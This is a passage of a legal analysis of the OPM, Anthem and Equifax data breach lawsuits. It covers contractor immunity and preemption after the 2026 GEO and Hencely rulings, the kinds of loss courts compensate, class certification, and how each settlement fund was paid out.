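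The victims sued KeyPoint for negligence, breach of contract, invasion of privacy, and negligently misrepresenting or concealing facts. They also sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and various state statutes on data breaches and unfair and deceptive trade practices. Because most of these claims came from state law, KeyPoint later had another possible defence.

### What a contractor can borrow from the government

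Nobody can sue the US government without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. The Supreme Court first gave contractors a related protection in *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company had built dikes along the Missouri River for the government, and the project eroded a neighbour's land. The Court held that the company owed the neighbour nothing because it had done exactly what the government directed, under valid authority from Congress. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) explains that making the company pay would in effect have made the government pay, which the government had not agreed to.

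The government's immunity protects a contractor only if Congress validly authorised the work and the contractor stayed within that authority. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to protect an advertising firm that had sent recruiting text messages for the Navy. According to Inside Government Contracts (2016), the justices did not precisely define the limits of the protection, but they noted that the firm had violated both federal law and the government's instructions.

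General Dynamics Information Technology, another government contractor, won immunity in a case about automated phone calls. A federal health agency had hired the company to tell people about HealthCare.gov, the government's insurance marketplace. The agency supplied the phone numbers and the script, authorised the automatic dialler, and told the company to leave a recorded message. Craig Cunningham, who received one of the calls, sued under a federal law that restricts automated calls (Midpage's *Craig Cunningham v. General Dynamics*). The Fourth Circuit held in 2018 that the company was immune because the government had authorised what it did.

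Some courts have also protected contractors accused of poor work. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit dismissed claims that a contractor had failed to contain an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico effectively. *Fifth Circuit Reaffirms Breadth of Yearsley Immunity for Government Contractors* (Inside Government Contracts, 2021) called the ruling a reminder of how broad the immunity can be. KeyPoint needed a similarly broad reading because it could not point to any order from OPM like the health agency's call list and script.

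### Why Jackson thought KeyPoint was immune

Everyone agreed that KeyPoint had a valid contract with OPM. Jackson therefore asked whether the complaint plausibly alleged that KeyPoint had violated federal law and OPM's explicit instructions, or had gone beyond its authority under the contract.

The victims first argued that KeyPoint had violated the Privacy Act. Jackson rejected this because the Act imposes duties on agencies and does not let anyone sue a private company. The victims then argued that KeyPoint had broken its contract, since the Act requires an agency to apply the same privacy rules to a contractor that runs a system of records for it. Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that the contract contained such terms, but found no facts in the complaint to show that KeyPoint had broken them. A thief had taken the login, so KeyPoint had not "disclosed" anything. The victims also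 complained about the missing software logs, but could not name a clause that required KeyPoint to keep any.

The plaintiffs also argued that a contractor loses its immunity if it does the work negligently. They cited a case about safety equipment on the Washington area's train tracks, in which the transit authority itself had accused a subcontractor of skipping safety tests that the contract required. Jackson thought KeyPoint's position was different because OPM had not disowned the company's conduct. The plaintiffs themselves had alleged in their complaint that OPM neither ended nor suspended the contract.

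This last point is weak evidence that OPM approved of KeyPoint's security. OPM had two million background checks a year to complete and may have kept KeyPoint because it needed the investigators. OPM was also a defendant in the same lawsuit, so both had reason to want little said about how the hackers had used a contractor's password to get in.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

The appeals court denied KeyPoint immunity because KeyPoint had not shown that OPM "authorized and directed" the conduct at issue. KeyPoint had never put its contract in the record. Jackson had counted that against the victims, who could not name a clause that KeyPoint had broken, but the appeals court counted it against KeyPoint because KeyPoint was asking for immunity. This seems fairer, since KeyPoint could have produced the contract and the victims, at that stage, could not make it do so.

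In the opinion, which the legal research site Cetient reproduces, the judges inferred roughly what the contract required from federal regulations. Those regulations required OPM to hold KeyPoint to the Privacy Act's standard of "appropriate safeguards". KeyPoint could claim immunity only if it had followed all the government's directions, including this one, even though nobody could sue it under the Act itself.

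The appeals court also found the allegations more specific than Judge Jackson had. The complaint accused KeyPoint of failing to encrypt investigation files, divide its network so that an intruder could not move around freely, monitor its systems continuously, and properly supervise its growing workforce. KeyPoint did not argue that OPM had ordered it to omit any of these measures.

The court's second reason was that OPM had no immunity for KeyPoint to share. Congress had waived it for Privacy Act claims, and the victims had stated a valid one. Derivative immunity exists mainly to keep a contractor from being held liable for the government's mistakes when the government itself is immune, but here the victims could sue OPM too. Jackson had relied on a passage in the Act that treats a contractor's staff as agency employees. The appeals judges replied that the passage exists to extend the Act's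 criminal penalties to contractors, so it hardly suggests that Congress wanted to give contractors more protection from civil suits than the agency has.

This second reason is less convincing than the first. OPM had lost its immunity only for willful violations of one statute, whereas the victims accused KeyPoint of ordinary negligence under state law, so OPM might still have been immune from the same claims. But the first reason was enough to decide the matter. The judges also noted that neither OPM nor the Justice Department had endorsed KeyPoint's claim to immunity.

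The ruling only allowed the case against KeyPoint to continue. KeyPoint could still have produced its contract later and tried to prove that OPM had approved its security arrangements.

### The defences nobody ruled on

Williams agreed that KeyPoint was not immune, but he wrote separately to suggest a defence it had overlooked on appeal: preemption, the rule that federal law sometimes displaces state law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a manufacturer pay for a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer had warned the government of the dangers.

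Williams thought preemption could protect more than immunity, which covers only what the government expressly directed. Preemption can block any state lawsuit that interferes too much with a contractor's federal work. He saw a plausible case for preemption here because vetting and protecting federal employees is a federal matter, and Congress had already written detailed rules in the Privacy Act. He worried that 50 states would "pile on" with their own rules, and that contractors would pass the cost back to federal agencies in higher prices.

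Contractors would probably raise their prices if they could be sued, but this is not obviously a reason to excuse them. Jackson noted that the government would not reimburse KeyPoint for any damages, so the company could pass the cost on to OPM only by bidding higher for later work. A competitor with better security could then underbid it. If nobody can sue a careless contractor, the agency may pay less, but only because the people in its files bear the risk.

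KeyPoint raised preemption after the case returned to Jackson. The parties settled before she ruled on that issue or decided whether the economic loss rule barred the negligence claims.

The victims also lacked proof of how the hackers had got the login. Their lawyers conceded that the case against KeyPoint "turned on a single allegation", that the hackers had used KeyPoint credentials to enter OPM's systems. It was unclear whether hackers had taken any of the named plaintiffs' data from KeyPoint's own systems in 2013, so the victims had to show that KeyPoint's carelessness had led to the theft from OPM. KeyPoint would presumably have answered that OPM had chosen to let people log in with only a password, a gap that the House committee had criticised.

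### What KeyPoint paid

KeyPoint's share of the $63 million settlement was $3 million, a little under 5 percent. That is about 14 cents for each of the 21.5 million people whose background checks were stolen. KeyPoint owed nothing towards the victims' attorneys' fees, which OPM was to pay separately.

Under the proposed settlement, none of KeyPoint's $3 million could go back to the company, whereas unclaimed money from OPM would return to the Treasury. Any special payments to the named plaintiffs would come out of the $3 million, and the administrator would use the rest to pay claims before drawing on OPM's share. At the minimum payment of $700, the whole $3 million would cover fewer than 4,300 people.

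OPM and KeyPoint faced different legal risks, so the settlement split does not measure who was more to blame. OPM was subject to a statute that guarantees at least $1,000 to anyone who proves a willful violation and a financial loss, and KeyPoint was not. KeyPoint also had several defences that might have ended the case against it. No court found that it had been negligent, or even that it owed the victims a duty of care. A later plaintiff can cite the 2019 ruling to show that a contractor is not immune for security failures the government did not order, but the $3 million is only the amount both sides accepted to avoid litigating the remaining questions.

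### Two Supreme Court rulings in 2026

The Supreme Court has since made both immunity and preemption harder for a contractor like KeyPoint to use. The first case, *GEO Group v. Menocal*, involved a company that ran an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees said the company made them clean common areas under threat of solitary confinement and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that it was following the immigration agency's instructions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*, the trial judge found that the agency had not explicitly required these policies. The judge refused to end the case, and GEO appealed without waiting for a trial.

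In February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the ICE contractor had to wait until after trial to appeal. Mann's *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal* quotes Justice Kagan as writing that *Yearsley* provides "a defense to liability, not an immunity to suit". A party with immunity can avoid a trial without showing that it obeyed the law. A contractor that relies on *Yearsley* is arguing that it did nothing unlawful, and an appeals court can correct a wrong ruling on that question after the trial. Kagan also rejected the idea that a contractor can derive sovereign immunity from the government.

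This undercuts Jackson's dismissal of the claims against KeyPoint, which she based on the view that immunity left her without the power to hear them. The Fourth Circuit had taken the same view in the case over the HealthCare.gov calls, according to Justia's *Cunningham v. General Dynamics Information Technology, Inc* (2018). After *GEO*, a judge should treat the contractor's argument as an ordinary defence, which the defendant normally has to prove. A contractor that relies on its contract will have to show it to the court. The appeals court's second reason for ruling against KeyPoint, that OPM had no immunity for it to share, also matters less now that contractors cannot share the government's immunity.

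*GEO* would not have changed the order of events in the OPM case, because KeyPoint won before Jackson and the victims appealed. The ruling matters more to a contractor that loses its first attempt to end a case, which must now usually hand over documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court will consider whether it was following orders. In the Law360 article, lawyers who advise contractors say they expect this to give plaintiffs more leverage in settlement talks and to lead some contractors to charge the government more for the added risk, much as Williams had feared.

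The second case bears on the preemption defence that Williams had suggested. Fluor, a military contractor, employed an Afghan, Ahmad Nayeb, at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. Nayeb was a Taliban operative who in 2016 built a bomb on the base, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and blew himself up near a crowd gathering for a race, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor, because its supervisors had let Nayeb walk around unescorted for nearly an hour when base rules required them to keep him in constant view.

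Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts held that federal law displaced his claims because they arose from combat. In April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor* (text at FindLaw). Justice Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor when the government told it to do what it is being sued for. He repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much it must cool. State law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and state law.

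KeyPoint's contract looks much more like the air conditioner contract than the helicopter contract. OPM wanted background checks and appropriate safeguards for the files, and nobody has suggested that it forbade KeyPoint to encrypt them. KeyPoint could have satisfied both OPM and a state's negligence law.

*Hencely* also weakens Williams's argument about prices. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states may regulate federal contractors like any other company, even if this indirectly burdens the government's work. A higher price for background checks is such a burden.

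KeyPoint could still have made two arguments. First, the Army had found that Fluor broke its instructions, while OPM had not accused KeyPoint of this in court. Second, a conflict with a federal statute can still displace state law, and Williams had also relied on the Privacy Act. But the Act requires the same kind of care as negligence law, and it does not mention protecting contractors from state lawsuits. Thomas pointed out that Congress has granted such protection when it wanted to, as it did for contractors that test atomic weapons.

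Justice Alito pointed out in his dissent that Fluor was likely to defend itself by blaming the military, which had screened Nayeb and approved him despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. The court would then have to examine the military's decisions, and perhaps sensitive documents. A trial in which KeyPoint blamed OPM's login rules could have run into the state secrets privilege in the same way.

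*Hencely* did not decide whether Fluor was negligent, or whether the bomber's crime broke the chain of causation. But the majority let a soldier sue an American company, over the government's objection, for carelessly giving an enemy operative the opportunity to attack in a war zone. A contractor that loses files to foreign spies, or an AI developer that loses model weights while working for an agency, will find it hard to argue that its federal contract entitles it to more protection than Fluor received.

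## Which losses have courts been willing to compensate?

To recover damages, victims must prove a loss that can legally be compensated, even if the defendant has no immunity. Judges in the three cases were most willing to accept claims for money that victims had lost or spent. They were less consistent on claims that customers had overpaid for security or that stolen information loses value.

A judge deciding standing asks only whether the victim suffered a real injury. To win damages, the victim must also show that the law she is suing under allows compensation for that kind of injury, and prove how much the injury is worth. Most of the rulings below decided motions to dismiss, so a judge who "accepted" a theory usually just allowed the plaintiffs to try to prove it.

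Which losses courts will compensate depends heavily on the state. By May 2016, *In re Anthem, Inc. Data Breach Litigation*, before Judge Lucy Koh in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, consisted of 127 separate cases. Judge Koh had the parties pick ten claims to test first instead of ruling on every claim under every state's law. The plaintiffs chose five, Anthem three, and the other Blue Cross companies two.

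### Money lost to fraud

If a thief charges $500 to a victim's card and the bank refuses a refund, the victim has lost $500, plus whatever it costs to repair her credit. Other effects of fraud are harder to price. Joseph Blanchard, a plaintiff in *In re Anthem, Inc. Data Breach Litigation*, which Koh ruled on in February 2016, said that someone had opened or tried to open at least ten credit accounts in his name, that his credit score had fallen by about 130 points, and that he had spent more than 60 hours on the problem. A court could estimate the cost of the lower score from any extra interest he paid on later loans.

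Equifax argued that three plaintiffs with unauthorised card charges had suffered no injury because they did not say when the charges occurred or whether the bank had refunded them. Judge Thrash of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia held that they did not have to say either that early in the case. A refund would still have reduced their damages at trial. Banks refund most fraudulent card charges, so many fraud victims lose more time than money.

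### Protective spending and lost time

People who buy credit monitoring can show what they spent, and often that they bought it because of a particular breach. Judge Thrash relied on this when Equifax blamed other breaches for the fraud. He reasoned that even if the fraud had come from somewhere else, people had still spent money in response to the Equifax breach. The cost of monitoring is therefore a useful claim for victims of a foreign state, since they can buy protection whether or not the thief ever commits fraud.

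The defendant can argue that the spending was unnecessary, especially if it offered the same service free. OPM offered it free, and about 3.2 million people had signed up by March 2022, roughly 15 percent of the 21.5 million whose background checks were stolen.

In 2018, a Georgia appeals court refused to award monitoring costs to patients of Athens Orthopedic Clinic because they faced only an increased risk of harm. Thrash said the Equifax case was different because its victims had already spent money and some had already suffered fraud. That distinction mattered less once the Georgia Supreme Court revived the patients' lawsuit.

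Koh reached opposite results on the cost of monitoring under the laws of two states. In May she accepted it as a loss under California contract law. Anthem told one plaintiff, Coonce, in March 2015 that his information had been stolen. Five months later he learned that someone had used his debit card number, and he spent $312 on monitoring and identity theft protection. His claim might have been difficult to prove at trial, because the stolen records are not known to have included card numbers.

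In February, however, she had rejected monitoring costs under New York's main consumer protection statute. She followed a 2008 ruling that New York law did not compensate people for guarding against identity theft. In that case, Harley-Davidson had lost a laptop containing information on about 60,000 members. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, she did not need to decide whether monitoring costs counted, because the plaintiffs had already alleged an economic injury by claiming that they overpaid for security.

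Lost time is harder to value because victims have no invoice for hours spent on the phone with a bank. Thrash counted time and effort among the injuries of Equifax's victims but did not have to put a dollar value on them. The settlement set compensation for lost time at $25 an hour for up to 20 hours, according to the law firm Willkie.

The appeals court in *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* treated time taken off work as a financial loss. In their 2022 settlement papers, the victims' lawyers also cited an 1882 New York case for the rule that people must prove what their lost time was worth. The settlement covered time away from hourly work and paid leave from a salaried job, so someone who dealt with the breach in her free time could not have claimed for that time.

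### Security that customers paid for and did not get

Under the benefit of the bargain theory, a company that fails to deliver the security a customer paid for owes her the difference in value. Anthem's members paid premiums, and its privacy notices said it had safeguards in place. If it lacked reasonable safeguards, the members had bought a worse product than Anthem promised. They did not need to show that the thief had used their data for fraud, so it did not matter whether the thief was a criminal or a spy.

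The plaintiffs still had to find the promise in their contracts. In February Koh dismissed the California contract claim because the complaint did not identify any term that Anthem had broken. The plaintiffs rewrote it, and in May she held that four plaintiffs' contracts had incorporated Anthem's privacy policies. She compared their loss to that of a tenant whose landlord fails to hand over the promised premises. Such a tenant can recover the difference between the agreed rent and what the premises were worth.

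Anthem objected that the plaintiffs could not show that any of their premiums were earmarked for security. Koh answered that California law requires only a reasonable basis for calculating damages, even if the result is approximate. She did not think Anthem could escape liability on the ground that it had never told customers how much of their premiums it spent on security.

Other judges have been less receptive. In 2014 a federal judge in Washington called a similar claim "too flimsy to support standing". In a case against the video game retailer GameStop, the judge noted that paying and non-paying users had the same privacy policy, so the plaintiff could not show that he had paid for it. Koh distinguished that case because all of Anthem's customers paid. In February she had distinguished a case about Sony's PlayStation Network, which was free, on the same ground when she accepted the theory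 under California's Unfair Competition Law. She also accepted it under New York's consumer statute.

Koh seems right that a customer should not lose a claim because the price of data security was not itemised. Someone who buys a car with faulty brakes does not need to know what the brakes cost. But it is hard to estimate how much less an insurance policy is worth when its data security is weak. An economist could survey customers about what they would have paid, but few people compare insurers' security when they choose a plan, and the difference in price might be small.

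The theory also excludes people who have no contract with the company that was hacked, and even some who are in its insurance plans. Daniel Randrup was in a plan that Anthem administered for his employer. Anthem's agreement with the employer stated that it was not meant to benefit anyone else, and it did not mention Anthem's privacy policies. Koh dismissed his contract claim for good. She contrasted him with Steve Kawai, a California state employee, whose plan's agreement had 11 pages on privacy and no such disclaimer.

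The theory helped plaintiffs even less against Equifax. Nineteen of the 96 plaintiffs said they had contracts with the company because they had obtained its monitoring or identity protection services. Thrash dismissed their contract claims because they had not alleged that they read or relied on the privacy policy, and because the terms of use also ruled out damages. The other plaintiffs argued that Equifax had unfairly profited from their information and should give up some of the money. Thrash rejected this claim too, because third parties had supplied the information and the plaintiffs had never expected Equifax to pay for it.

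### The market value of personal information

The plaintiffs also argued that personal information is worth money and that theft makes it worth less. Koh accepted this argument under California contract law. Anthem wanted the plaintiffs to show both that a robust market existed for their information and that the breach had hurt their ability to sell it, but she declined to require both. She added that their allegations about criminals trading stolen records on the black market could support an inference that the information had market value and that the breach had reduced it.

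The weakest of the financial theories is that victims lost the black market value of their data. The black market price of a Social Security number measures what a thief can gain from it rather than what the owner has lost, since she was never going to sell it to a criminal.

The theory also led to an odd result under New York's consumer statute. A victim who spent $312 on monitoring could not count that money as harm, but she could claim for an unmeasured fall in the value of her name and birth date. No New York state court had decided whether the statute covered such a fall in value, so in February Koh relied on cases about standing and contracts, which she admitted were not perfectly analogous.

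A California ruling about a medical group's data breach seems sounder. According to the law firm Severson, the court accepted that medical services without data security are worth less than the services patients were promised, and that one patient could claim for monitoring. It rejected the argument that the patients' information had lost value.

### Distress and the loss of privacy itself

When a spy takes someone's mental health history, distress may be the main harm. Seventeen of the 38 individuals in the larger OPM complaint said the breach had caused them stress, but the Privacy Act does not compensate them for it. Judge Jackson wrote in *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* that the Act gives no claim to people who are "merely aggrieved" by the theft of their information, or even actively worried about it.

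In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a private pilot named Stanmore Cooper, who had hidden his HIV diagnosis from the aviation authorities, sued for humiliation and distress after the Social Security Administration disclosed his medical records to the Transportation Department. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that "actual damages" in the Privacy Act means proven financial loss. The phrase could have covered distress, but courts read a law narrowly when it allows people to sue the government. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that distress is often the only harm an invasion of privacy causes.

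Other laws offer victims a little more. New York's consumer statute requires actual harm, but not necessarily financial harm. Still, Koh cited a case in which a federal judge rejected claims for anxiety and lost privacy because misuse of the plaintiff's data was only a possibility. In negligence cases, many states allow damages for distress only if the plaintiff was also physically injured, with some exceptions.

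Thrash went furthest on privacy, writing that the compromise of personal information is itself an injury under Georgia law. But he had to distinguish an earlier Georgia case, in which a customer sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for selling their records to Walgreens and lost. He pointed out that Equifax's victims had spent time and money and that some had suffered fraud. A later judge could therefore read his ruling as requiring more than the theft itself.

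Courts have not agreed on how to value lost privacy either. CareFirst's customers can recover only nominal damages, a token sum that marks the violation of a right. The California contract rule that Koh applied would not allow even that, because it requires a plaintiff to show "appreciable and actual damage".

### Fixed sums set by statute

Some statutes set minimum damages, so victims don't have to prove how much they lost. The Privacy Act guarantees at least $1,000 to a person harmed by a willful violation. However, the Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that only people with actual damages qualify for the minimum, and *Cooper* then limited actual damages to financial loss. A victim who suffered only emotional distress therefore can't claim the $1,000, but a financial loss of even $5 is enough. The victims' lawyers in *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach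 Litigation* quoted *Cooper*'s phrase that financial harm counts "no matter how slight."

Equifax faced a bigger threat from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets damages of $100 to $1,000 a person, or $14.7 billion to $147 billion for 147 million people. Judge Thrash dismissed the claim, partly because Equifax had not "furnished" the data to the hackers. He also held that the stolen data was not a "consumer report". The hackers had taken names, Social Security numbers and similar details from older records, not active credit files. Such details are the most useful to an identity thief, but the statute did not cover them because they do not bear on whether someone is creditworthy.

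Most claims under other states' consumer protection laws survived. Equifax argued that many of these laws cover only "consumer transactions", and that most plaintiffs had never had such a transaction with the company. Thrash thought courts had read the requirement loosely enough to let the claims proceed. But he held that under seventeen of the laws, Equifax had no duty to disclose its weak security to people it had no dealings with.

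The plaintiffs also sued under state breach-notification laws because Equifax had waited 41 days to announce the breach. Judge Thrash let many of these claims continue but dismissed those brought under laws, such as Connecticut's, that he found only government officials could enforce.

California has since made such cases more expensive for companies. Its Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, originally set damages at $100 to $750 per resident when a thief takes certain unencrypted personal information because a business lacked reasonable security. Residents do not have to prove a financial loss. The victims of the three breaches could not use the law because the thefts happened before it took effect.

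### What $120 and four hours of leave would bring

Suppose a victim spent $120 on credit monitoring, took four hours of paid leave at $30 an hour to deal with the breach, and suffered no fraud. Her losses come to $240 at most. The table shows what she might recover from each organisation if she won on every other issue.

| Theory | OPM, under the Privacy Act | Anthem, under California contract law | Equifax, under Georgia negligence law |
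|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Monitoring | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Paid leave | $120 | Uncertain | Up to $120 |
| Benefit of the bargain | Nothing | Part of her premiums | Nothing |
| Lost value of her information | Nothing | Accepted, but no price set | No clear ruling |
| Distress | Nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Loss of privacy | Nothing | Nothing without actual damage | Accepted, but no price set |
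| Fixed sum | Raises her total to $1,000 | None | None |

She would recover the most from OPM if she could prove that its failure was willful, because she would get $1,000 instead of her $240. Against Anthem, if she had paid $4,000 a year in premiums and a jury decided that weak security made the insurance worth half a percent less, she would get another $20 for each year. If she sued under New York's consumer statute instead, she would lose the $120 for monitoring under Koh's ruling.

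She would also need a court willing to hear her case. The federal court in Washington, D.C., probably would, because the appeals court there found that victims of the OPM breach faced a substantial risk and counted reasonable protective spending as an injury. A federal court in California might too, because of Anthem's promises to protect her data. Federal judges in Georgia usually look for some misuse of the data, so she might have to take her claim against Equifax to a state court. A federal court in Virginia would probably refuse to hear her case.

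Every amount in the table depends on an earlier link between the victim and the organisation. OPM held her file, and the Privacy Act set rules for protecting it. Anthem took her premiums and made her a promise. Equifax held its victims' records without a contract with most of them or their consent. Judge Thrash found that Equifax had a duty to protect them because, on the facts alleged, it knew of a foreseeable risk to its security and did not take reasonable measures against it. None of these rulings allowed a claim by someone whose information the defendant had never held.

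### From one person's loss to a class

Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $240, which is less than the fee for filing a federal lawsuit. The claim is worth bringing only if a judge lets one person sue on behalf of millions. To certify a class action for damages, the judge must find that the questions class members share predominate over those that differ from person to person.

Whether OPM ignored its auditors is the same question for every victim, but whether an employee bought credit monitoring because of this breach, and whether she needed it, varies from person to person. Fraud claims are even harder to resolve together, because each victim has to show where the thief got her information. In *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, the victims' lawyers acknowledged that they might have had to propose splitting the case into a single trial on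 whether OPM broke the law and caused the breaches, followed by separate proceedings on each person's losses.

Even if only 1 percent of the 21.5 million victims had a financial loss, and a judge spent ten minutes on each claim, those proceedings would have taken about 18 years of full-time work. The $1,000 minimum would not have solved this, because each victim must prove some loss to qualify for it.

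Benefit-of-the-bargain losses are easier to handle as a class claim because an expert can estimate one average overpayment and apply it to every customer. The contracts may still differ, as Randrup's and Kawai's did, and the judge must check that the expert has measured only the loss caused by the broken promise.

A settlement avoids most of these difficulties because the judge does not have to consider whether a trial would be manageable. This allowed Equifax to settle with 147 million people whose losses no court could have examined one by one.

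Courts have rarely certified data breach classes over a defendant's objection. In May 2022, the OPM victims' lawyers could identify only three consumer data breach classes that a judge had certified for trial, in cases against the hospital operator Triad of Alabama (2017), Chili's owner Brinker (2021) and the hotel company Marriott (2022).

In 2023 appeals courts vacated the class certification against Marriott and part of the one against Brinker. The following year the judge in the CareFirst case certified a class of customers who had all suffered the same injury, a broken promise. That injury could be proved for a million people at once, but because only nominal damages were available, each of them could recover almost nothing.

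## How much did the three settlements cost, and who got the money?

The OPM, Anthem and Equifax class settlements were nominally worth a total of $558.5 million, or between $1.46 and $2.93 per person whose records were stolen, depending on the settlement. Most of those people received no money. Very few filed claims in the OPM and Anthem settlements, while so many filed in the Equifax settlement that the cash offered to each claimant shrank to a few dollars.

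| | OPM | Anthem | Equifax |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 21.5 million | 78.8 million | 147 million |
| Settlement fund | $63 million | $115 million | $380.5 million, plus up to $125 million if needed |
| Fund divided by people affected | $2.93 | $1.46 | $2.59 |
| Time from discovery to final approval | 7.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Fees for the victims' lawyers | $7 million, on top of the fund | $31.05 million, out of the fund | $77.5 million, out of the fund |
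| Claims filed | More than 27,000 | 1.41 million | About 15 million by late 2019 |
| Typical payment | $700 or somewhat more | Credit monitoring, or $50 | Credit monitoring, or a few dollars |
| Unclaimed money | Returned to the Treasury | Paid for longer credit monitoring | None returned to Equifax |

Anthem's class had 79,150,325 members, according to the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2018), written by Judge Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That is slightly more than the 78.8 million usually reported, perhaps because the class included everyone Anthem had notified about the breach. Some accounts put the class at only 19.1 million.

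### Why OPM paid so few people

OPM's settlement covered only people who had lost money or paid work time, because the Privacy Act compensates nobody else. They could claim for buying credit monitoring or similar protection, checking or freezing their credit reports, or dealing with identity theft. The losses had to occur between 7 May 2014, the day Hacker X2 got in, and 31 January 2022. Each valid claim paid at least $700, which is 70 percent of the Act's $1,000 minimum, and people with larger documented losses could get up to $10,000.

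The *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for an Order Granting Preliminary Approval*, the victims' lawyers' account of the terms, shows that claimants needed less proof than they would have at trial. People who bought protection between late April and the end of 2015 had to document the cost and attest that they bought it because of this breach. People claiming fraud losses did not have to show how their data got from a Chinese spy to a thief. The claims administrator considered when the fraud happened, whether the thief used the kind of information OPM lost, and how the claimant explained the connection.

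The $63 million could have paid 90,000 people the full $700 each, or about 0.4 percent of those affected. Just over 5,000 people shared $4.8 million, according to Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025). They received roughly $950 each on average, and the total equals about 22 cents for each of the 21.5 million people affected. The administrator found fewer than a fifth of the claims payable. Federal News Network's *Settlement in 2015 OPM data breach* gives a slightly lower total payout of $4.7 million.

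The administrator used KeyPoint's $3 million first, so the government contributed only about $1.8 million of the $60 million it had promised, and the remaining $58.2 million was due to go back to the Treasury. The government also paid for notices and administration, starting with a $3.5 million deposit that Judge Jackson required in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Preliminary Approval Order* (2022). The victims' lawyers received $7 million, which was more than all their clients received together.

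Daniel Girard, the lead lawyer for the victims, told Government Executive that everyone who submitted the required proof was paid, and that claimants had several chances to submit it. But the claims period opened seven years after OPM announced the breaches, when many people would no longer have had receipts for credit monitoring they bought in 2015.

The administrator's notices also went to the people with the least reason to have bought their own identity protection. It emailed those who had signed up for OPM's free protection, because it had their addresses. Two federal unions emailed their members, but everyone else had to learn about the settlement from advertisements or the news.

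The *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for an Order Granting Preliminary Approval* states that people without a financial loss were not in the class and gave up no claims. Government Executive therefore seems to be mistaken in reporting that nearly all 22 million victims lost the right to sue, although the right they kept was worth little.

When Jackson approved the settlement in October 2022, the president of the American Federation of Government Employees, the union that had sued, called it "a significant victory for rank-and-file Federal employees" (MeriTalk). For most of those employees, the free protection Congress ordered was worth more. OPM signed two contracts for it, one worth $340 million and the other up to $416 million. Together they could cost twelve times the settlement fund, and more than 150 times what the victims received from it. The Government Accountability Office,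 which audits federal spending, thought that OPM was overpaying and that so much insurance was probably unnecessary.

### How Anthem's $115 million was divided

Anthem could not get any money back, so it had nothing to gain from a low number of claims. Every class member could get help from a fraud specialist without filing anything. Those who filed could choose at least two years of credit monitoring or, if they already had monitoring, up to $50 in cash. The settlement set aside another $15 million for out-of-pocket costs of up to $10,000 a person. Claimants had to submit documents and state that the expense was related to the breach, but they did not have to prove that the breach had caused it.

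The administrator mailed notices to 54.9 million people and emailed 5.15 million. It had no address for more than 23 million others, whom it tried to reach with advertisements on social media and in *People* and *Good Housekeeping*. Only 1.8 percent of the class filed a claim, though that was far higher than the roughly 0.2 percent in the consumer settlements over breaches at Target and Home Depot.

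Because so few people claimed, those who did got more. Koh expected them to receive at least four years of monitoring, or the full $50. About $3.3 million would still have been left for two security and privacy organisations. Koh was concerned about this, and the parties agreed to spend nearly all of that money on longer monitoring for the class.

Koh also treated the small number of objections as a sign that the class approved of the settlement. Of the 79 million class members, 28 objected and 406 opted out. But about 98 percent of the class had not claimed the free monitoring, so most had probably ignored the notice.

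The law firm Hunton reports in *Judge Grants Final Approval of Record Data Breach Settlement* that $51 million went to the victims, $31.05 million to their lawyers and $23 million to the company that administered the settlement. These sums leave about $10 million of the fund unexplained. The victims' share comes to about $36 per claim, or 64 cents per class member.

The lawyers had asked for $37.95 million, a third of the fund. Koh had appointed a team of four law firms, but 53 firms billed for the case, with 329 people working almost 79,000 hours. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Adopting in Part Special Master's Report and Recommendation* (2018) describes how she asked a retired judge, James Kleinberg, to review the bills. Kleinberg thought the lawyers had charged too much for temporary staff and duplicated some work, and he recommended cutting more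 than $7 million. Koh instead awarded 27 percent of the fund, slightly above the usual 25 percent in her circuit. She told the lead lawyers that she would not have appointed them if she had known they would "pile on 53 law firms", according to the Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ, but she also thought the results were exceptional.

She had two reasons for thinking the $115 million was enough. One was how it compared with what the victims might have won. Their expert used black market prices to value the stolen information at $10 a person, or about $792 million in total, so the settlement was 14.5 percent of that. Anthem's expert put the value at $4 a person, which would make the settlement about 36 percent of what the victims could have won. Neither percentage is very informative, because both rest on black market prices.

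Koh also compared the settlement with Target's $23.3 million consumer fund and Home Depot's $27.2 million one. But she recognised that both retailers had paid much more to banks and card companies. Target paid $39 million to a group of financial institutions and agreed to pay $67 million to Visa. Home Depot paid about $25 million to financial institutions and more than $140 million to large card issuers. Banks can show exactly what they spent on refunding fraud and replacing cards, and they have the money and the motive to sue for it. When a Social Security number or a medical identity is stolen, there is usually no one in that position.

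### Why the Equifax settlement has five different prices

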